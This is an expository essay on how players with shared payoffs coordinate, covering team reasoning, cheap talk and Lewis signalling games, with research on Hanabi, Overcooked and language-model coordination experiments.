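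One objection to the principle of payoff dominance is that it assumes what it should explain. If all players accepted it and knew that the others did, each would have a good reason to follow it, but the same would be true of a principle of choosing the worst equilibrium. The argument for payoff dominance therefore has to rest on something other than each player's best reply.

Following the principle can also be dangerous if the partner might not follow it. Suppose the row player in the climbing game is sure that the partner will choose column 1 or column 2. Row 1 is worth choosing only if the chance of column 1 is above 30/41, or about 73 per cent. Otherwise row 3, which yields 0 against either column, is safer. In the penalty game, the principle does not determine which of the two outcomes with a payoff of 10 to choose.

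Harsanyi and Selten had a second criterion, risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is safer when players are unsure of each other. Garrido-Merchán attributes the failures of independent learners to a conflict between the two criteria, and gives a team with two actions per player as a minimal case. But the criteria cannot conflict in a team that small. Risk dominance there compares the two equilibria by multiplying what each player would lose by switching actions alone. The payoffs after a mismatch are the same for both equilibria, so the product is always larger for the better one. In the first two rows and columns of the climbing game, the products are 41 × 41 for the equilibrium worth 11 and 37 × 37 for the one worth 7. The criteria can conflict in a two-player team only if there is a further action, such as row 3.

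### Asking what "we" should do

The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed that people in such games often reason as a team. A player who reasons this way asks which rule would be best for both players if both followed it, and then does their own part. In Hi-Lo that rule is to choose Hi, and the players can reach it without first predicting each other's choices.

Team reasoning explains why Hi seems so obvious, but it does not remove the risk that a partner will choose differently. A team reasoner does well in Hi-Lo as long as more than a third of potential partners choose Hi, for whatever reason. In the climbing game, a team reasoner whose partner chooses column 2 gets −30.

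Choices in Hi-Lo cannot show whether people actually reason like this. The main rival account, level-k reasoning (closely related to cognitive hierarchy theory), assumes that some people, at level 0, choose without any strategy. People at level 1 choose the best reply to level 0, people at level 2 choose the best reply to level 1, and so on. If level 0 picks at random in Hi-Lo, a level-1 player has an expected payoff of 1 from Hi and 0.5 from Lo, so everyone from level 1 upwards chooses Hi, as a team reasoner would.

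The two accounts differ on the climbing game. If level-0 players choose at random, two level-1 players choose their third actions and earn 5. Two level-2 players choose row 2 and column 3 and earn 6. From level 3 upwards they earn 7, so no level reaches 11. The learners took these same steps.

### A laboratory test

In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points*, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2024) distinguished between the two accounts using games in which all successful outcomes have the same payoff. Players then need a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option that stands out so that each player can expect the other to choose it.

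Students at the University of California, San Diego, received cards naming two American presidents and one Chinese city, and shuffled them so that nobody could use their order. In the coordination game, two students who could not communicate each won $5 if they chose the same card. Other students first picked any card they liked and then won $5 if they guessed what someone else had picked. In a third group, paired students each won $5 if both identified the card that an earlier participant had judged to be different from the others.

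Level-k reasoning implies that choices in the coordination game should resemble the guesses, because strategic players start from what others find salient. Team reasoning implies that they should resemble the choices of the odd one out, because "choose the one that differs" is a rule that both players can follow. The percentages choosing the city were:

| Cards | When guessing | When coordinating | When seeking the odd one out |
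|---|---|---|---|
| James Buchanan, Franklin Pierce, Tianjin | 46 | 64 | 87 |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Shanghai | 51 | 38 | 92 |
| Abraham Lincoln, George Washington, Tianjin | 16 | 22 | 80 |

With the obscure names, the coordination choices fell between the other two, which suggests that many students were reasoning as a team. With famous presidents, the coordination choices looked much more like the guesses. Gneezy and Rottenstreich conclude that prominent options distract people from a rule they could otherwise have used.

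Their figures imply that the distraction lowered the chance of two students matching from 47 per cent with the obscure names to about 33 per cent with Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, no better than picking at random. If they had chosen the way the students looking for the odd one out did, they would have matched 87 per cent of the time.

An earlier study by Bardsley and colleagues, which Gneezy and Rottenstreich discuss, found that Dutch and English participants coordinated in different ways. When Dutch participants were offered Mannheim and four capital cities, 17 per cent guessed that others would pick Mannheim, but 44 per cent chose it when trying to coordinate. English participants offered Calais and four capitals mostly converged on Paris. Bardsley and colleagues took this as a sign of skill, since each group had found a method that worked, but the American results suggest that the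 skill is less reliable.

Every match in these games paid the same, so the experiment shows how people choose between equally good equilibria, not how often they would risk −30 for a chance of 11. It also shows that people with identical interests can fail to do better than chance, even when they could use a rule that would satisfy those interests. A slight difference between the players' payoffs can be enough to keep them from coordinating on an obvious focal point, as a later section describes.

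### Talking before playing

If the players can talk first, the obvious solution is for one to say "let's both choose Hi". The message is cheap talk, since it doesn't directly affect payoffs and binds nobody. Jamison (2020) asks in *Valuable Cheap Talk and Equilibrium Selection* when such talk should work.

In Jamison's model, the players announce intended actions for as long as they like before the game. They share a rough initial forecast of how each will play. At the start, an announcement is credible if the speaker would want to carry it out once the other player believed it and replied to it. Later announcements must also make sense as replies to the forecast or to what the other player has been saying. Credible announcements gradually change what both players expect, and the players may start the conversation over. Jamison proves that if the conversation settles, it settles at or very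 near a Nash equilibrium, and that players who talk sensibly reach an efficient one.

Other models of cheap talk allow a babbling equilibrium, in which listeners ignore everything, so speakers have no reason to say anything useful. Jamison excludes this by assuming that players understand each other's words and cannot disregard a credible announcement. That is plausible for two people who speak the same language, but it assumes they have already coordinated on what the words mean and whether to act on them. This coordination problem also arises when an adviser has private information to report.

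A shared payoff makes announcements easier to believe. In the stag hunt that Christianos and colleagues use as an example, two players get 4 each if both choose A and 2 each if both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose B gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A player who intends to choose B gets 3 instead of 2 if the other chooses A, and so would say "A" anyway. In the climbing game, where the payoff is shared, a player who intends to choose row 2 wants the partner to choose column 2, and so has good reason to announce row 2.

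Jamison, summarising earlier laboratory experiments, reports that two-way talk before the game makes efficient outcomes much more common, even when the efficient equilibrium is the riskier one. In the bakery, one conversation could be enough to move the pair from 6 a day to 7. It does not have to happen in the evening, when the baker cannot be reached, because the best plan has the baker do the same thing every day.

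## Hanabi: partners who learned the same game apart

Talking before a game helps if the players already understand each other's words. In the card game Hanabi, players can give only a few fixed kinds of hints, and much of what a hint means depends on convention. A convention is one of several workable ways to coordinate or give signals meaning, and it helps only if both sides use it.

Two to five players work together to build five stacks of cards, one in each colour, running from 1 up to 5. Each colour has ten cards: three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and a single 5. Players hold their cards facing away from them, so they see every hand but their own. On each turn a player does one of three things:

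- play a card, which costs the team one of its three lives if the card isn't the next one its stack needs;
- discard a card, which earns the team a hint token;
- spend a token on a hint, which points out every card of one colour or one rank in another player's hand.

The team starts with eight tokens and scores a point for each card on the stacks, up to 25. Under the official rules, a team that loses all three lives scores 0, but some researchers let it keep its points. In *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), Bard, Foerster and colleagues proposed the game as a test for AI and calculated that a team can give at most 29 hints, too few to state the colour and rank of all 25 cards it needs to play.

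Hanabi is a team problem in Marschak and Radner's sense. The state is the order of the deck, each player observes the other players' hands and the moves so far, and everyone receives the same score. Radner's theorem does not apply, because the choices are discrete and each move changes what the others know. A Hanabi team can therefore have many equilibria.

### What a hint means

Suppose a game has just begun and your partner tells you that your second card is red. If you can see no other red cards, yours is equally likely to be any of the ten, and three of those are 1s. Taken literally, the hint gives you a 30 per cent chance of playing the card successfully. If you both hint at a single card only when it can be played, you can be sure it is a 1. But if your partner uses colour hints to mark cards worth keeping, you may well lose a life by playing it.

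Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, measured how much people convey in this way. They took 425 two-player games, played by 155 people, from a public website. For every card played, they calculated the chance of failure given only the visible cards and the literal content of the hints. The average was 31.4 per cent, but only 5.3 per cent of the plays failed. They prove that the two figures would agree over many games if the partners' choices conveyed nothing beyond their literal content and the players had no other source of information, such as a chat window. These players had help in reaching a common system, because the website's community publishes its conventions and teaches them to newcomers (*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI Agents*, 2026).

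### High scores together, low scores apart

Most Hanabi programs learn by self-play, in which one training run controls all the players and improves their strategies together. This works very well when players keep the partners they trained with. The best two-player learner that Bard and colleagues report averaged 23.92 points.

They then took ten agents from separate runs of another learning program and paired them with each other. Each scored 20 or more with a copy of itself, but scores dropped sharply in mixed pairs, and some agents scored almost nothing with any new partner. The agents had attached different meanings to the same hints. One gave a colour hint to tell its partner that the fourth card was probably safe to discard, while another used different colours to indicate which card to play.

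In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) found an even larger gap with twelve agents from separate runs of a stronger program. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs. In one pair, an agent hinted at a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took the hint to mean "play your second card".

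The learners in the climbing game failed because they settled on a low-value equilibrium. In Hanabi, each training run finds an excellent equilibrium, but it differs from run to run. The game's five colours are interchangeable, so swapping their roles in any plan gives another plan with the same expected score. The colours can be permuted in 120 ways, so the best plans tie, like the two outcomes worth 10 in the penalty game. Agents from different runs lack a shared convention, even though their payoffs are identical and their skill is close to the maximum.

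Researchers call this problem zero-shot coordination. Agents built by different designers must cooperate without having practised together or exchanged messages beforehand. The designers may agree on a general training method, but not on conventions for the particular game.

### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues illustrate their solution with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and earn a payoff only if they pull the same one. The payoff is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. Two agents that train together will settle on one of the nine and earn 1, but another pair may settle on a different one. Strangers who each choose among the nine at random match only one time in nine, for an average payoff of 0.11. If both pull the tenth lever, they earn 0.9 every time. Agents trained by self-play would never learn to choose it, because partners who train together can earn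 1 instead.

Other-Play changes the training so that agents discover the tenth lever:

1. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are the relabellings that leave its rules and payoffs unchanged. In the lever game these are all the ways of reordering the nine equal levers, and in Hanabi they are the permutations of the colours.
2. Before each training game, the program draws a random relabelling for each player separately. A card that looks red to one player may look blue to the other.
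3. The agents learn in the usual way to raise their shared score. A rule such as "a red hint means play your newest card" stops paying, because the partner usually sees a different colour. "Play the card that the hint points to" works under every relabelling.
4. After training, the designer switches the relabelling off, and the agents meet their new partners.

If J(π₁, π₂) is the expected score from a pair of strategies, self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), while Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over all symmetries φ. Suppose that both lever-pullers choose the tenth lever with probability p and otherwise a favourite among the nine. After relabelling, their favourites coincide one time in nine, so the Other-Play score is

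0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

This is highest at p = 1, where both always pull the tenth lever.

In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues combined Other-Play with an additional task in which agents learn to predict whether their own cards are playable. The average scores were:

| Training method | With training partner | With agents from other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
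| Self-play with prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents lost almost nothing with their own partners and gained up to 20 points with strangers. Hu and colleagues also tried training based on level-k reasoning, without success. The lever game shows why this failed, because the best reply to a partner who chooses at random is any of the nine levers worth 1, and level-1 players have no way to agree on one.

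Other-Play resembles team reasoning by designers about which training method to use. Hu and colleagues prove that if one designer uses Other-Play, the other can do no better than to use it too, as long as the labels carry no meaning of their own. But an agent trained with Other-Play to pull the tenth lever earns nothing with a self-play partner that always pulls the fourth.

Relabelling the colours does not remove every arbitrary convention. One Hanabi agent trained with Other-Play used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a convention that is unchanged by all 120 permutations of the colours. Among agents trained with Other-Play alone, those with the simplest neural networks cooperated almost perfectly, but more complicated networks allowed different strategies to develop.

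*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) examines ties of this kind in a lever game with two rounds. Suppose two players have just matched on one of two equal levers. They are sure to match again in the second round if both follow the rule "repeat your choice" or both follow the rule "switch". Relabelling the levers doesn't favour either rule, so the designers also need a common way to break ties.

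Hanabi is an easy case for this method because its rules are fixed and everyone knows how to score it, so the designer can list the symmetries. *OvercookedV2* (2025) points out that in a cooking game the symmetries differ from kitchen to kitchen, and someone has to specify them beforehand. The method is harder to apply to most real work, where nobody has a list of the symmetries.

### People as partners

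A convention can fail even without hidden cards. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks can see the whole kitchen. The cooks earn 20 points each time they put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and serve it. The researchers recruited 60 people, and each person played in five kitchens with one type of agent.

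Agents that had trained with a model of human play did better than self-play agents in three of the five kitchens, and about as well as the best of them in the other two. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents usually acted as if all traffic would go one way, and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. In another kitchen, a self-play agent waited for soup from the top pot while its human partner was filling the bottom one. In a competitive game such as chess, an opponent's unexpected mistake helps you, but a partner's unexpected move can hurt you both. People partly made up for the agents' poor coordination by learning their habits during play, and the differences between agents were smaller than in simulations with an artificial partner that could not adapt.

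Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, trained an agent with many partners in many kitchens. They tested it with 73 people in two kitchens it had never seen. It scored higher than all five rival agents, four of which had trained in those kitchens, and people rated it as more adaptable. Varying the kitchens alone did not produce a common convention, as agents from separate training runs still acted differently in the same situation, such as when holding an onion below a pot.

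Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to each play one game of Hanabi with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. These averages include the points scored in games where the players lost all their lives, which happened in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play agent and 85 per cent with the self-play agent.

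Fukushima and colleagues analysed a larger set of 2,040 games, first published in 2017, in which 228 people played with one of three hand-written agents. The first, Outer, gives informative hints without predicting what the person will do next. The second, Intentional, chooses each hint to prompt a particular action. The third, Full, does the same and also interprets the person's hints as prompts for particular actions.

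| Human player's partner | Failure rate predicted from literal content | Actual failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% |
| Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% |
| Full | 38.5% | 14.4% |
| Another person | 31.4% | 5.3% |

Outer's hints ruled out more possible cards across the whole hand than the other agents' hints, but people made the most mistakes when playing with Outer. A hint was more useful when the agent chose it to prompt a particular action.

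People did worst when they played cards that no hint had pointed to. When two people played together, the literal information implied that 68.5 per cent of these plays would fail, but only 22.3 per cent did. With AI partners, it implied that 72.2 per cent would fail, and 84.3 per cent did. People may have drawn unintended inferences from the agents' moves, but game records alone cannot show why people chose those cards.

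Under the official scoring, pairs of people averaged 18.5 points and people with AI partners averaged 7.2. This difference cannot be attributed entirely to the AI partners, because the human pairs came from a website whose community teaches conventions, while the people paired with AI came from a separate experiment.

In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) tested newer methods with simulated human players, which they trained on more than 100,000 two-player human games. Each agent played 1,000 games with them, except the language model DeepSeek-R1, which played 100. A team that lost all its lives scored 0.

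| Agent | Average score with simulated people |
|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 |
| Trained with an imitation of human players | 19.41 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 |
| Self-play | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with human conventions explained | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 |

The simulated people averaged 22.76 with each other. Off-Belief Learning came close to this without using any human games. Training starts with an agent that interprets earlier moves as if its partner had chosen them at random, so hints convey little beyond their literal content. A second agent then learns to interpret moves as if the first had made them, and so on, up to the fourth agent in this test. Separate runs are less likely to produce different conventions, because they all start from the literal meaning and each level builds on the one below. Agents can therefore work well with partners they have never met, but only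 if their designers train them for it.

### Does ordinary language supply the convention?

Self-play agents start with no language, so they unsurprisingly invent incompatible codes. Language models learn from human writing, so one might expect them to share enough meanings to understand each other and us.

Some evidence supports this. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 language models on Hanabi, with ten games for each team size from two to five. The best models averaged about 15 to 18 points, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced people. In a harder version where the models had to keep track of the game themselves, teams of Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 and teams of o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams that mixed the two models scored in between instead of collapsing as self-play agents do. But the paper tested only this one combination, the models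 date from 2025, and teams kept their points after losing all their lives.

Explaining a convention in words does not always teach a model to use it. In Dizdarević and colleagues' experiment, a description of the human conventions raised DeepSeek-R1's average two-player score from 5.43 to 9.91, but the model still scored 0 in at least half of its games. With three players, the description made almost no difference, raising the average from 14.38 to 14.62.

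Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested the idea more directly with small games. In one, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob must guess which. Both gain 10 if he is right and lose 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn a light on or off for free, or pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. Each player can also end the game for a small payoff. If Alice uses the light, Bob guesses correctly when they share a convention for what it means and wrongly when their conventions are opposite. Signalling with the light therefore has a higher expected payoff than the safe 5 from removing the wall only if the chance that they share a convention is above 75 per cent.

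Most of the models used the light anyway, and pairs of different models averaged well below 5. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, then chose "on" for the cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, reasoned that the natural convention was "on" for the dog.

When Hayler and colleagues asked models to write programs for the game, many tried to base a convention on alphabetical order. Some matched the cat, which comes first, with "on". Others treated "off" and "on" as 0 and 1 and matched the cat with "off". Even the order of the animals depends on the language, since in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

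Pairing a model with a copy of itself does not reliably solve the problem. Gemini 3 Pro could coordinate with itself because it used the same meaning consistently. But when the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was an identical copy, it removed the wall in about 5 per cent of cases instead of 75, and as Alice it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) finds that copies of a model tend to choose the same action, which helps when they need to match but hurts when they need to do different things, as the two taxis did.

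In other games, language did supply a convention. In a tiny version of Hanabi, programs from different models independently matched the letter A with the number 1 and C with 2, and scored almost perfectly. Older methods that ignore labels get a safe but lower payoff in this game. In a guessing game that rewards ordinary inferences from hints, language models did as well as people.

But words can also distract players from a better solution. In one lever game, one lever paid slightly more than the others and another was marked with a big red arrow. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a program that chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro reliably chose the lever that paid most. The famous presidents in Gneezy and Rottenstreich's experiment had a similar effect on students.

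GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast had high failure rates in seven of the nine games. Stronger models are not consistently better at these games. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, found the safe strategy in the cat and dog game, but much larger ones did not. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2.

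Hayler and colleagues then gave all the agents a short written principle: avoid any action that relies on an arbitrary convention, such as a signal whose meaning could just as well be reversed. This is much like a verbal form of Other-Play. The agents consistently removed the wall and earned 5, and failure rates fell in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and five for GPT-5.2. However, the principle made agents too cautious in games where they could have formed a convention as they played. Developers must also agree on the text beforehand. If they can do that for this game, they could instead agree that "on" means cat, which would raise the payoff from 5 to 10.

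## An adviser with the same payoff who is ignored

In the cat and dog game, Bob misread the light when he and Alice gave it opposite meanings. The light can also fail because Bob ignores it and Alice, knowing this, doesn't use it to tell him anything. Neither can then gain by changing alone, although both would like the light to work.

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the simplest model of this problem in his book *Convention* (1969), to explain how signals can have meaning purely by convention. Chance picks one of several equally likely states. An adviser sees the state and sends one of several messages, and the principal sees only the message and chooses an action. Sending a message doesn't itself affect payoffs. Exactly one action fits each state, and both players get 1 if the principal chooses it and 0 otherwise.

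Suppose a harbour has two channels, east and west. Each day only one is safe, and each is safe on half of all days. A watchman (the adviser) can see which one it is and shows a red or a green lamp. The pilot of an incoming ship (the principal) sees the lamp and picks a channel. The chance that the ship arrives safely is:

| Watchman's rule | Red east, green west | Red west, green east | Always east | Always west |
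|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red if east is safe, green if west is | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Green if east is safe, red if west is | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always red | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always green | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two entries worth 1 are Lewis's signalling conventions. They work equally well, and nothing about red or green favours either.

### Why babbling is an equilibrium

Now suppose the watchman tosses a coin to choose the lamp, and the pilot always goes east.

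1. The lamp tells the pilot nothing, so each channel is still safe with probability 1/2 whatever its colour. Every rule the pilot could follow brings the ship in half the time, and always going east is as good as any.
2. The pilot goes east whatever the watchman does, so every rule the watchman could follow also brings the ship in half the time. Tossing a coin is as good as any.

This is a babbling equilibrium, with an expected payoff of 1/2 although the pair could get 1. Unlike the players stuck at Lo in Hi-Lo, either player here could deviate alone without losing anything. If the watchman began to show red only on days when the east channel was safe, the ship would still arrive half the time, and a pilot who noticed the pattern could then raise the payoff to 1.

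Babbling is an equilibrium in every cheap-talk game. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* that when interests can differ, deciding whether any equilibrium gives the listener more than babbling is NP-hard. With a shared payoff and enough messages, an optimal equilibrium is easy to find. The adviser reports the state and the principal takes the best action for it, which is team-optimal and therefore an equilibrium.

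### Three channels and a wasted lamp

With three channels and three lamps, the pair can also settle on an equilibrium that conveys part of the information. Suppose the watchman shows red if channel 1 or channel 2 is safe, and either green or blue, at random, if channel 3 is. The pilot takes channel 3 on seeing green or blue, and picks between channels 1 and 2 at random on seeing red. The ship always arrives when channel 3 is safe and arrives half the time otherwise, so the payoff is

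(1/2 + 1/2 + 1)/3 = 2/3

Ignoring the lamps would give 1/3, and a full signalling convention would give 1.

Green and blue mean the same thing here, while red has to cover two states. Reserving green for channel 2 would fix this if both the watchman and the pilot switched. If only one of them does, the payoff falls to 1/2, because the other still takes green to mean channel 3. This equilibrium is therefore harder to leave than babbling with two lamps, where one side could change without lowering the payoff.

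The equilibrium in which the pilot ignores the watchman would be easier to leave if the watchman never used the blue lamp. The pilot could then decide that blue would mean channel 2 without lowering their shared payoff, and the watchman would gain by starting to use the blue lamp.

### Can the adviser simply speak up?

A watchman who could speak could shout "Take the west channel!" Economists disagree about how much such talk achieves. According to *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), some ask scathingly why anyone would tell the truth when talk is cheap, while others assume that communication leads people to an efficient equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin reject both views. Against the first, they argue that people act on what they hear, and that a listener's mistake also hurts a speaker whose interests are close enough to the listener's. Against the second, they argue that people who prefer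 different equilibria can lose much of the benefit of coordinating by arguing over which one to choose.

In their first example, a company must give a new employee, Sally, either a demanding or an undemanding job. Only Sally knows whether her ability is high or low, and each is equally likely. Both sides want the job to match her ability, though they value a match differently. If she tells the truth and the company believes her, her average payoff is 1.5 and the company's is 2. In the babbling equilibrium, the company ignores what she says and always gives her the undemanding job, so her average falls to 0.5 and the company's to 1.5.

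Farrell and Rabin call this babbling equilibrium "absurd". To stay in it, the company would have to treat "my ability is high" as noise, although both sides speak English and Sally has no reason to lie. Farrell and Rabin argue that people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe what was said.

Joseph Farrell had turned this idea into a formal test in 1993. A neologism is a message that nobody uses in the equilibrium but whose literal meaning the listener would understand, such as "the state is in the set X". It is credible if the speaker would gain from being believed when the state is in X, but not otherwise. An equilibrium is neologism-proof if no credible neologism exists.

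Babbling in the harbour fails this test. Suppose the pilot always goes east and the watchman shouts "Take the west channel!" Being believed raises the payoff from 0 to 1 if the west channel is safe and lowers it from 1 to 0 if the east channel is safe, so the watchman wants the pilot to believe the shout only when it is true. The same argument rules out every equilibrium of Lewis's game worth less than 1, including the one with the wasted lamp, because each action fits only one state.

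When interests differ, the test can instead rule out the most informative equilibrium. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she reveals it, the company hires her for that task, and she gets 2 while the company gets 5. If she keeps it secret, the company's best choice is to hire her as a manager, and each gets 3. She can say "I won't tell you", and the company should believe her, since she prefers 3 to 2 whichever task is worth doing.

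Like Jamison's model of talk before a game, Farrell's test assumes a shared language, which Hanabi agents from separate training runs lack. People can lack one too. Farrell and Rabin mention that the modern Greek word for "yes" is *ne*, which can make an American visitor feel that someone has swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no".

### How signals can acquire meaning without a language

Without a shared language, a convention has to develop from use. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues (2009), in *Evolutionary dynamics of Lewis signaling games*, study a large population of advisers who meet a large population of principals at random. Strategies that earn more than the average spread, through reproduction or imitation. If x_i is the share of advisers who use strategy *i*, W_i is its average payoff and W is the average payoff of all advisers, then

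dx_i/dt = x_i(W_i − W)

and the same rule applies to the principals.

Suppose everyone in the two-channel harbour is babbling, and a fraction ε of each population switches to the convention "red for east, green for west". A watchman who has switched earns 1/2 with an ordinary pilot and 1 with a pilot who has also switched, for an average of 1/2 + ε/2. Everyone else still earns 1/2. The convention therefore spreads, however small ε is. Huttegger and colleagues show that the two signalling conventions are the only stable outcomes, and that almost every starting point leads to one of them.

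This result holds under small changes to the model. Signalling took over in more than 98 per cent of simulations with 1,000 advisers and 1,000 principals. If one per cent of each new generation adopts a strategy at random (a "mutation"), about 98.7 per cent of each population ends up following the same convention. Babbling becomes stable only when the mutation rate reaches a third.

Individuals can also learn to signal from their own successes. *Some dynamics of signaling games* (Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues, 2014) explains this with a model based on urns. The watchman has one urn for each state, containing red and green balls, and draws a ball to decide which lamp to show. The pilot has one urn for each lamp, containing balls marked "east" and "west". Whenever the ship arrives safely, each puts back the ball they drew and adds another like it.

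If each urn starts with one ball of each kind, the pair begin by babbling and succeed half the time. Suppose the first success comes when the east channel is safe, the watchman shows red and the pilot goes east. Next time the east channel is safe, the watchman will show red with probability 2/3, and a pilot who sees red will go east with probability 2/3. The overall chance of success rises only from 0.5 to 0.514, but further successes reinforce the pattern. For two equally likely states, mathematicians have proved that this process reaches a signalling convention with probability one. The learners need to observe only their own payoffs and may not know they are playing with someone else.

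### When one state is much likelier

Babbling can last if the principal does well without advice. In *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, Skyrms considers a case like a harbour whose east channel is safe on 90 per cent of days. Pilots who ignore the lamps and always go east arrive safely 90 per cent of the time. If half the watchmen always show red and the other half always show green, a pilot who starts to follow the lamps arrives safely only half the time.

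More generally, suppose the likelier channel is safe with probability *p*, and a fraction ε of the watchmen adopt a signalling convention. A pilot who follows the signals earns 1/2 + ε/2, and one who ignores them earns *p*. Following the signals is worthwhile only if ε is above 2*p* − 1. That threshold is zero when the channels are equally likely to be safe, 20 per cent when *p* is 0.6, and 80 per cent when *p* is 0.9. A few watchmen are therefore enough to start a convention only in the first case.

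Skyrms points out that populations are more likely to get stuck in babbling when the states' probabilities are more unequal, but they also lose less by it. At p = 0.9, perfect signalling would add only 0.1 to the payoff. Listening is more worthwhile if the rare state matters more, as the presence of a predator does. In the harbour, if a safe arrival on a west day were worth nine times as much as one on an east day, babbling would be as unstable as it is with equally likely channels.

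Experimentation also helps signalling start. Skyrms reports calculations by Hofbauer and Huttegger in which advisers and principals experiment at the same low rate. Babbling is then unstable unless the probability of the more likely state exceeds a threshold between 0.78 and 0.79. If principals experiment twice as often as advisers, babbling is unstable however unequal the states' probabilities are. Signalling can also start more easily if people tend to meet others of their own kind, because the few who use a convention then meet each other more often.

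### When there are three states

Skyrms describes simulations with three equally likely states in which populations start from random strategies. None ended up babbling, but about 4.7 per cent of starting points led to equilibria like the one with the wasted lamp. Pawlowitsch (2008), in *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system*, proves that evolution can get stuck in such equilibria. The urn learners can also end up with synonyms for one state and a single signal for two others.

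Skyrms had written in 1996 that the emergence of meaning was "a moral certainty", and later conceded, "I was wrong."

Huttegger and colleagues' 2009 simulations show how much the outcome depends on the size of the population and the amount of experimentation. The share of runs that ended in a full signalling convention, or close to one, was:

| Advisers and principals (each) | No mutation | 1% mutation | 5% mutation |
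|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93% | 94% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 41% | 63% | 80% |

Mutation helps populations escape from poor equilibria, but it also causes mistakes once they have reached a good convention. In the runs that reached a good convention, the average payoff was about 0.98 with 1 per cent mutation and 0.90 with 5 per cent.

### Learning programs and people

Condorelli and Furlan (2024), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, tested whether two simple learning programs would come to communicate. The sender saw one of six numbers, evenly spaced from 0 to 1, and chose one of six messages with no initial meaning. The receiver saw the message and chose one of eleven numbers, also from 0 to 1. The receiver lost the square of the distance between its choice and the sender's number. The sender's loss was the same except for a bias. The researchers varied this bias from 0 to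 0.5 in steps of 0.005 and ran 1,000 simulations at each level.

Each program estimated how well every choice had worked and usually picked the best, but it also experimented, gradually less over time. Most pairs settled within a million rounds. They reached the fully informative equilibrium, with no loss for the receiver, only when the bias was close to zero. The receiver's average loss would have been 0.117 in a babbling equilibrium. Longer experimentation brought the results closer to the best equilibrium, much as mutation did in the evolutionary models. Giving the sender three extra messages slowed learning without changing the result much.

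Condorelli and Furlan note that earlier machine-learning research had mostly studied agents with common interests and found that they learn to communicate. But such agents generally train together, so, like the Hanabi agents, they may not understand partners they haven't trained with.

People can also create conventions from scratch. In *Experimental Evidence on the Evolution of Meaning of Messages in Sender-Receiver Games* (1998), Blume, DeJong and colleagues had small groups play signalling games with messages that had no prior meaning. The groups developed shared meanings fairly quickly. *David Lewis in the Lab* (2015) used similar methods and found that meaning can emerge in a wider range of settings.

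In *Evolution of Communication with Partial Common Interest*, Blume, DeJong and colleagues found that Farrell's test, neologism-proofness, did not reliably predict which equilibrium people would reach in laboratory games where interests coincide only in part. People did not always reach an equilibrium at all. These results do not count against the test where interests coincide fully, as they do in Lewis's game.

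### Not knowing which words the other person knows

Even people who share a language may be unsure of each other's vocabulary. Lewis thought a convention requires common knowledge, meaning that both sides know it, know that the other knows it, and so on without end. In *Higher-Order Uncertainty About Language*, Blume and Board (2013) study what happens when this chain ends after finitely many steps.

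In one of their examples, a customer in a hardware shop wants a bow saw, a hacksaw or general information about saws, with equal probability. The customer and the clerk receive the same payoff:

| Customer wants | Clerk shows a wide selection | Both saws | Hacksaw only | Bow saw only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bow saw | 7 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Hacksaw | 7 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| General information | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

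Every customer can ask for "a saw", but only a few know the term "bow saw". If it is common knowledge that a customer knows both terms, the best plan is for the customer to say "bow saw" only when they want one, and for the clerk to hand over a hacksaw when asked for "a saw". This gives an average payoff of 26/3, or about 8.67.

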